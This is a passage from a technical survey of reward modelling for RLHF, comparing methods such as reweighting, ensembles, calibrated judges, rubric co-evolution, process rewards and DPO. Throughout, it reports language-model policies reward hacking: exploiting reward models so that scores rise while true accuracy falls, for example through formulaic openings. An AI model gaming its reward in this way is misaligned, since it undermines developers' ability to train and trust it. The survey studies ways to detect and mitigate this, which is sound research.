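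*Cooper* (2025) reports a similar comparison in mathematics. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on 500 problems fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating the reward model prevented this drop, but stopping the run with the fixed model at its peak would have given almost the same accuracy.

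### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweighted the existing ones. This is the counterpart of weighted likelihood for dynamics models. When the policy has changed from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$, each comparison's training loss gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

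where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write count for more. With unlimited data, this gives the reward model that best fits preferences between the current policy's responses. An unweighted one fits the old policy's responses best, and the two differ if no available reward model can represent people's preferences exactly.

On a summarisation task, a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with a fixed reward model. With two rounds of reweighting this rose to 73.6%. However, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty, measuring it from the policy at the start of each round instead of from the original. They separated the two changes in single runs:

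| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model, fixed reference | 59.6% |
| Fixed reward model, moving reference | 67.5% |
| One reweighting, moving reference | 68.6% |
| Two reweightings, moving reference | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the gain came from moving the reference. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write then keeps about 99% of its weight. The likelihood of a whole response can change by a much larger factor, so the weights still had some effect, but the result is weak evidence that reweighting can replace new labels.

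*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) offers another way to reuse old labels. It adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. Compared with using a fixed reward model, it reports faster training and better results on a separate test set.

### When the labels are wrong

A robot always observes the true next state, but a label on a new response supplies only the labeller's opinion. If $r_J$ is the reward that the labels reflect and $r^*$ is the ground truth, the reward model's error has two parts:

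$$r_\phi - r^* = (r_\phi - r_J) + (r_J - r^*)$$

Fresh labels from the same judge reduce only the first part. If the judge likes pointless bullet points, labelling a million new responses will only teach the reward model this preference more precisely.

Wolf and colleagues used the same simulated judge for the labels and the final evaluation. So did Asghari and colleagues, as well as Ackermann and colleagues in their main tests. Using the same judge for both made the second part of the error zero, so their results are a best case.

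The problem is worst when the policy supplies its own labels. Suppose a language model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. If training samples many answers and rewards the most common one, it will nearly always reward the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training makes the policy converge on its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

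Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on new responses with synthetic labels. In three of four settings, this method did worse than PPO with a fixed reward model. On summarisation with a small Qwen model, for example, its win rate was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for PPO.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested retraining using an outside measure of success. They trained a language model for clinical counselling against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then averaged 3.39 over the last part of training. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

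The researchers identified 20 behaviours that the policy had exploited and built about 15,000 new pairs in which only the rejected response showed any of them. Adding these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. Psychologists didn't label the new pairs, so this doesn't show that fresh labels from them would fail. The preferred responses also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so its other mistakes could carry over to the new one.

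Updating the reward during training worked better. In their method, Dynalize, a separate language model reads 32 responses every five steps and looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty each time. Another language model checks every response against the current list, and the policy loses 0.5 points for each behaviour found:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

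Here $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. Late in training, MindEval scores averaged 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged these results, but Dynalize had a similar advantage under another judge, Kimi-K3 (4.05 against 3.59).

Unlike relabelling with the same judge, the penalties add a second source of judgement. But they can penalise a behaviour only after it has appeared and the language model proposing them has identified it as a fault.

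A developer can also check a corrected reward model before training with it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and scoring them with both the original and corrected reward models. If the correction raises the scores of responses with a certain behaviour relative to other responses to the same prompt, training will probably make that behaviour more common. The forecast may stop working once the policy has changed a lot, so the developer has to repeat the check on new samples.

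### Ensembles and penalised scores

An ensemble of reward models can lower a response's score when its members disagree, much as MOReL penalises simulated transitions. The simplest method is to use the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score these responses:

| Response | True reward | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0 | 6, 1, 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
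| Bad, overrated by all three | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Using the lowest score protects against the error that only one model makes. Neither method protects against the shared error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles with a gold reward model in place of human judges and concluded that they were effective. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some errors.

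Reward models built from the same pretrained language model start with the same internal representation of text. If that representation doesn't distinguish a thorough answer from a merely long one, training each copy on a different sample of preferences won't help. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. These generalised better, but the policy could still exploit them.

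*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reported a similar result with several language models judging a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Combining their judgements made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy fell, because the policy had found tricks that worked on all the judges.

Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, this was no better than using the latest one. By the fourth round, ensembles of 160-million-parameter models came close to the results of pooling all the preference data. Ensembles take more computation because every reward model has to score every response.

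### Separating low scores from disputed ones

Uncertainty can also come from people disagreeing about which response is better. If three of five annotators prefer one response, a Bradley-Terry model trained on that share learns a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. It would learn the same difference if all five thought the responses were nearly equal and split three to two because they chose somewhat randomly.

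Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the learned standard deviations have no fixed meaning.

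Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, which are labels for whether a response exceeds a low quality threshold $\tau_1$ and a high one $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 16% chance of exceeding 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. A cautious developer can score each response by a low quantile, such as the value it exceeds 90% of the time. The two responses then score −1.28 and −2.56. In best-of-N tests, selecting responses by lower quantiles led to better gold scores.

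The tests compared the anchored models with a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, another trained on majority votes, and a mean-and-variance model without anchors. These three performed similarly under best-of-N. Under PPO, the majority-vote model and the unanchored variance model quickly got worse, while the anchored models stayed stable.

Fang and colleagues attribute the decline under PPO to reward hacking. PPO can produce responses that best-of-N would almost never sample, and it depends on the size of score differences as well as their order. Training on majority votes treats a 3–2 split as unanimous, which exaggerates the score difference. Unless the developer rescales the scores, larger differences weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

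It isn't clear that modelling variance caused the improvement. The anchor labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models, and none of the three baselines had this information. The results also varied by benchmark. With one set of DeepSeek labels, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, against 71.7% for the vote-share model, but on PPE-Preference it was 58.2% against 59.3%. Disagreement between people is also different from a lack of data. People might all agree about a new kind of response even though the reward model's score for it is badly wrong.

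### A judge that reports calibrated probabilities

A calibrated score already takes uncertainty into account. If a calibrated judge scores each solution in a set at 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses such a judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics. The judge has about 26 billion parameters. It gives the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, without access to the reference answer and without writing any text.

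They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the probabilities, which removes a bias towards whichever option comes first. They then correct the average $p$ with two fitted numbers:

$$r = \sigma\big(1.036\,\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} - 0.556\big)$$

This turns 0.8 into about 0.71. The two numbers came from 1,024 labelled solutions by four other language models and stayed fixed during training.

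Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 100 steps with each of four rewards, keeping everything else the same. One of the rewards was random, to test whether reinforcement learning improves the model regardless of what it rewards, as can happen with Qwen models.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model judge | 75.5% |
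| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked about as well as the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.75 to +1.5 points for the difference. The random reward had no clear effect, so the gain came from the information the judge provided.

The experiment doesn't show that calibration produced this gain. The ordinary judge used the same language model, averaged over both orders, and had the same kind of correction fitted to the same solutions. It differed in how it produced the probability. It also didn't do clearly worse, since the interval for the calibrated judge's advantage ran from −0.5 to +3.1 points.

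To test calibration as the policy changed, they compared the judge's scores with the answer key on all 25,600 solutions written during training. They sorted the scores into ten bins and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of solutions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The error was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. The calibrated judge's average score also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. If the policy had been exploiting the judge, the score should have risen above the true accuracy.

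Calibration was worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on the 1,758 problems that the original model usually failed, with partial credit for solutions that went wrong late. The judge's average predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, though the difference could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems, which would again require fresh labels.

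These are single runs with one small policy and a much larger judge. A longer run or a stronger policy might find errors that these 100-step runs did not.

### The KL penalty and short simulations

MBPO's short simulations stay near recorded real states. The KL penalty similarly keeps a language model near the policy whose responses the reward model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as the penalty's main purpose.

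Both also limit how much the policy can improve. Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's errors follow another with a mean of zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. For any policy within a KL divergence of $K$,

$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}, \qquad \text{average overestimate} \le \sigma_e\sqrt{2K}$$

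With $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, a limit of 8 nats allows a gain of up to 4 and an overestimate of up to 2. Reducing the limit to 2 nats halves both. Short simulations also restrict the possible gain, because the agent can't discover an improvement that lies many steps beyond its recorded states.

In MBPO, the starting states change as the agent gathers new experience. The reference policy in standard RLHF stays fixed, which may stop the trained policy from moving further from it even when that would be safe. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation test, moving the reference helped even with the original reward model. Weakening the penalty for departing from a fixed reference also helped, but not as much as their full method.

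Wolf and colleagues found that moving the reference can also fail badly. When they continued from the latest policy and measured the KL penalty from it, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. Restarting from the original language model each time was the most reliable choice. Their penalty was very weak, so the policy had probably overoptimised much more before the reference moved than it had in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment.

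## Can evaluators be trained for the policy they produce?

Decision-aware methods train a dynamics model for its effect on predicted value or real return, and researchers have tried similar methods on reward models and other evaluators. Rewarding each step of a solution for the progress it makes has worked well in mathematics. Researchers have so far tested training a reward model for the quality of the policy it produces mainly in small experiments. Larger systems update the evaluator and the policy together, but they train the evaluator to predict labels or separate responses, which is easier to measure than the quality of the resulting policy.

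### Which changes to a reward are harmless?

Just as two different dynamics models can be value equivalent, two different reward functions can rank all policies in the same order.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one such difference in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

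In potential-based shaping, all the potentials in an episode cancel except the first and last. If $\Phi$ is zero when the episode ends, the new return is $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

In standard RLHF, the only state before the end is the prompt, so shaping just adds a constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt. Other changes preserve less:

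| Change to the scores | Order of responses to a prompt | Order of all policies | Best policy, no KL penalty | Best policy, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for each prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all scores by one positive number | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Multiply each prompt's scores by its own positive number | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
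| Apply any increasing function | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |

For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.4 and 1. Its ranking accuracy is 100%. But a policy that always gives the middle response has a true reward of 0.6, while one that gives the best and worst responses equally often averages 0.5. The reward model scores these policies 0.4 and 0.5, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

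The training algorithm can make other differences in scores harmless. GRPO takes each sampled response's score, subtracts the average score for that prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores. Multiplying all of one prompt's scores by 10 therefore barely changes the updates from that prompt, although it would affect an algorithm that used the raw scores.

Some researchers have defined distances between reward functions that ignore harmless differences. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It converts both rewards to a standard form that removes shaping, then calculates their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen set of transitions:

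$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

A reward model can be a small distance from the true reward and still lead to the worst choice. The earlier reward model ranks the worst of 100 responses first and the rest correctly. If its scores are the numbers from 1 to 100, its correlation with the true reward is 0.94, which gives a distance of 0.17. With 10,000 responses, the distance would be 0.02, but full optimisation would still pick the worst one.

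In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed another family of distances, called STARC, after finding problems with earlier ones. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. The upper bound contains a constant that depends on the environment. In the example, the distance shrinks as the number of responses grows, but the regret stays as large as possible, so the constant has to grow too.

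Even equivalent rewards can differ in how fast a policy learns from them. A well-chosen potential can reward a good first step immediately, even if the original reward comes only at the end. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* showed theoretically that the difference in speed can be far greater if two rewards agree only on the best response.

### Rewarding each step for its progress

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a process reward model scores each step. Amrith Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If $V(s)$ is that chance after a partial solution $s$, the reward for step $t$ is

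$$r_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This $V$ is a value function for a task that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting.

Suppose a language model starts a problem with a 40% chance of success. The chance rises to 70% after its first step, falls to 20% after the second, stays there after the third, and ends at 0 with a wrong answer. The rewards are +0.3, −0.5, 0 and −0.2. An outcome reward would give the whole solution a 0, but these rewards show that the second step lowered the chance of success the most.

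The rewards add up to −0.4, the final result minus the starting chance. This is potential-based shaping with $V$ as the potential. If the training algorithm credits each step with all the rewards that follow, errors in the intermediate estimates cancel and can't change how policies rank. Some algorithms credit a step only with its own reward, which can speed up learning but allows those errors to change the ranking.

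The chance of success also depends on which solver finishes the solution. A solver that nearly always succeeds would recover from most bad steps, so every reward would be close to zero. Rewards would also be close to zero with a solver that nearly always fails. Setlur and colleagues therefore let the solver that defines $V$ differ from the policy being trained.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, scored individual tokens without any labels for steps. Their model, Q-RM, gives each token a number $Z$ and learns from pairs of complete solutions:

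$$P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected}) = \sigma\big(0.2\,(\bar Z_{\text{chosen}} - \bar Z_{\text{rejected}}) - 2\big)$$

$\bar Z$ is the average of $Z$ over a solution's tokens. In theory, $Z$ measures how much better a token is than the average alternative, up to a constant for each position. The derivation assumes the best policy is almost deterministic. The loss depends only on averages, so the labels for a single pair don't identify which token deserves the credit. The network has to infer this from patterns across many pairs.

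Q-RM was less accurate than an outcome reward model trained on the same data when both were tested on 787 pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set. But policies trained with Q-RM were better, both with PPO and with the simpler REINFORCE algorithm. The table shows the percentage of problems each policy solved on its first attempt.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
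|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 66.3 | 27.2 |
| PPO, Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 |
| REINFORCE, outcome reward model | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE, Q-RM | 72.1 | 34.5 |

With PPO, Q-RM needed about a twelfth as many training samples as the outcome model to reach the same results on GSM8K. Scoring tokens alone doesn't explain the gain, because two of the four other token-level models averaged about the same as the outcome model under PPO. How the model divides credit between tokens seems to matter, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure that.

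However, the reward model had 70 billion parameters and the policy it trained had 3 billion, and Chen and colleagues say that Q-RM depends on a strong underlying model. They didn't compare Q-RM with checking the final answers, although both datasets have answer keys. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, another token-level model scored slightly higher than Q-RM with PPO, but the difference was within the margin of error.

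*RLAnything* (2026) trains a step-level reward model alongside the policy. The reward model earns a reward when its judgement of a step has the same sign as a measure of the step's overall quality. The paper proves that this training makes the reward model better at predicting future outcomes, so the reward model too learns something close to a value function.

### Training a reward model for its policy

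A more ambitious approach is to choose the reward model that produces the best policy:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\pi_\phi) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\phi] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J$ is the average ground-truth reward. Optimal model design has the same two levels, with a dynamics model in place of $r_\phi$. The obstacle for language models is that developers usually can't measure $J$ without asking people.

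Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, proposed a general two-level formulation. For RLHF, they replaced $J$ with the likelihood of people's preferences between outputs of the policy itself:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\log P_\phi(\text{the preference a person gives})\big]$$

The gradient has two parts. One is the usual gradient for fitting preferences on the latest responses, which is what developers follow when they retrain a reward model on fresh labels. The other accounts for how a change in the reward model changes the responses that the policy writes. With the KL penalty and one response per prompt, the exact solution for the ideal policy gives

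$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

Raising a response's score makes that response more likely only if its score rises by more than the average. The multi-step problems that PARL covers have no such shortcut, and the method needs second derivatives.

This objective still isn't return, and it can favour a worse policy. Suppose one policy always writes excellent answers of equal quality. People choose between them at random, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.69 per pair. Another policy writes excellent and terrible answers equally often. Half of its pairs contain one of each and are easy to predict, so its average loss can be as low as 0.35. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, not language models, and reported needing up to 63% fewer samples.

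*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids second derivatives by training two copies of the policy. One copy maximises the current reward, and the other also tries to improve the upper-level objective. The algorithm then raises the reward for what the second copy does and lowers it for what the first does. The proof covers finite problems and guarantees only that the squared gradient approaches zero. Halving the bound on the squared gradient takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

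The experiment used a language model with only four layers, which learned to write cheerful tweets. A simple sentiment program supplied both the preferences and the final scores. The two-level method did better than both standard RLHF and alternating updates to the reward model and the policy. The second comparison is informative because alternating updates leave out the effect of the reward on the policy's responses. But the experiment doesn't show that the method works for models thousands of times larger or for preferences that a simple program can't calculate. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports gains on two benchmarks, but only for an approximation of its algorithm.

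Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, put true reward at the upper level by assuming that a learned model of the user's preferences is correct. They limit scores to between 0 and $B$ and find the scores that produce the best policy. These scores are $B$ for every response whose true reward is above the resulting policy's average and 0 for every response below it.

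The main example has a biased response with a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 90%, and a neutral response with a true reward of 2 and a starting probability of 10%. With $\beta = 1$, optimising the true reward gives an average true reward of 1.23, while optimising scores of 0 and 3 gives 1.69. Those scores are the true rewards multiplied by 3, minus 3, so keeping the true reward and cutting $\beta$ to a third would give the same policy.

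Thresholds make a real difference with three responses. Suppose the responses are equally likely at the start and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Scores | $\beta$ | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| Threshold scores (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| True rewards (0, 1, 2) | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.72 |

The threshold scores do better at the same $\beta$, but only by moving the policy further. At a given KL divergence, no scores can beat the true reward, because the penalised solution is already the best policy at that distance. The stronger argument for this method is that a learned reward contains errors, and a cap limits how far any one error can push the policy. Wang and colleagues report that their method won or tied more than 66% of GPT-4-judged comparisons with each alternative. They applied it while generating text, without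 training a new policy.

Another option is to tune a few settings of the reward. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) trains a policy with one set of reward-shaping weights, measures its average reward on validation prompts, and uses the result to choose the next set. This method needs no derivatives, but every trial requires a full training run, so it works for a handful of weights but not for the billions of parameters in a reward model.

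Choosing an evaluator by the policy it produces also requires deciding how long to train that policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared 4-billion-parameter judges with and without extra training. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policy trained with the extra-trained judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original judge was at 542. When the judges answered directly, the extra-trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout and peaked at 961, against 476 for the other. The paper also found that the most accurate version of a judge was not necessarily the best for training a policy.

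### Updating both when a program can check answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can measure something close to true return, so they could use the two-level objective directly. *Cooper* uses a simpler method, training the reward model after each policy update to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. A rule-based checker picks the correct solution from the policy's own attempts, and another language model makes the incorrect one by rewriting that solution to end in a wrong answer.

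When the checker accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it accepts only 63% of correct solutions because many present the answer in an unusual format. The method can therefore use accepted solutions as reliable training examples, while the reward model can also give credit to correct solutions that the checker misses.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The 29.2 is the average of the five scores the paper lists, although its summary column gives 38.9.

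| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The updated reward model improved on the checker by only about half a point, so developers who already have a checker would gain little from the extra computation.

The updated reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed within about half a point of 89.7% throughout training, and the fixed version scored 89.4%. So the benchmark showed almost no difference between the reward model that trained a good policy and the one that ruined its policy.

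### Updating both without an answer key

For open-ended tasks, several recent systems train a language model to write a rubric for each prompt. The rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge uses to score responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer and training the judge to recover preference labels. This improves how well they predict labels, but the objective doesn't include the policy.

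*EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge frozen and alternates between updating the policy for a fixed number of steps and updating the rubric writer using the policy's latest responses. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled responses get the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that with a fixed schedule like this, that happened for 27% of prompts at step 600 and 44% at step 1,000.

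Their system, RACE, switches to training the rubric writer when too many prompts have high, nearly identical scores. It saves prompts where the responses differ but the rubric barely separates them, and rewards new rubrics for widening the gap. If $m$ is the new gap between two responses and $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old one, then the reward is

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

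where clip limits the result to between −1 and 1.

The formula assumes that the response the old rubric scored higher is better. That order may be wrong, because these are the pairs with the closest old scores, and a fixed rule breaks exact ties. The rubric writer can therefore be rewarded for confidently preferring the worse response. This objective addresses low reward variance but doesn't check whether the new score differences are correct.

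RACE still did well in practice. Each method trained the same 8-billion-parameter model for 500 policy updates, and the final scores are averages over eight test sets. RACE scored 73.0, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1, and 63.5 for a conventional reward model. RLCER, another method that trains the rubric writer and policy together, scored 68.6, so updating the rubrics did not guarantee a better score than good fixed ones.

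The results also depended on how RACE trains the policy. Without the filter that removes uninformative prompts from policy updates, the average fell to 70.8, although the rubrics were almost as accurate on RewardBench 2 (48.7%, against 49.2% with the filter). The eight test sets mostly cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, so they make the results easier to trust but don't show whether RACE improves the open-ended writing that rubrics are meant to judge.

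*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) tests how much a reward model gains from a policy that keeps changing. Its theory is that optimisation steers the policy towards responses that the reward model scores very inaccurately, which makes them useful training examples. As predicted, freezing the policy lowered the reward model's average score on six benchmarks, but only slightly, from 77.3 to 76.5 with one policy and from 76.7 to 76.4 with another.

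### Using the policy as its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Writing $Z(x)$ for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, we can rearrange that solution to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

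The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

The policy's log-ratio now serves as an implicit reward, so a single round of training fits both the policy and the reward. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the same substitution reduces a two-level problem like PARL's to one level. The loss is then the DPO loss on responses from the current policy, and its gradient has an extra term for how those responses change as the policy is updated. Ordinary DPO omits this term because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

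DPO resembles *Mismatched No More*, which trains a dynamics model and a policy together to maximise a lower bound on real return, at least in the original version. But in DPO the shared objective is the likelihood of preferences, so improving it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 1%, and $\beta = 0.1$. Training lowers the chosen response to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.001%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, although the policy now produces the chosen response a tenth as often. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either.

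The implicit reward also tends to generalise less well than a separate reward model. Noam Razin and colleagues compared the two in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), using the same data, loss and underlying language model. They found that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in a response.

To see why, consider a simplified case in which every response is a single word and training changes only the numbers that the language model attaches to each possible word. If "certainly" and "never" don't appear in the data, learning to prefer "yes" to "no" doesn't change their scores relative to each other. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the response, which may be similar for "yes" and "certainly", so the preference can carry over.

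Razin and colleagues found that a language model could learn to recognise correct solutions to a difficult problem through its implicit reward, even though it couldn't produce them. This is evidence against the idea that the implicit reward does worse because the same network has to generate responses, which can be harder than judging them.

In Chen and colleagues' Q-RM experiments, DPO's implicit reward ranked complete solutions more accurately than Q-RM did. But when they used DPO's log-ratios as token rewards in PPO, the policy solved 68.7% of GSM8K problems and 27.4% of MATH problems, compared with 72.2% and 33.0% using Q-RM. In one worked example, DPO's implicit reward gave large rewards to line breaks but not to the numbers that decided the answer.

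Ordinary DPO scored 68.2% and 29.8%, slightly better than PPO with an outcome reward model (66.3% and 27.2%). But RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, scored higher than both when it used an outcome reward model (69.0% and 31.5%). In these tests, whether a separate reward model helped depended on the algorithm that used it.
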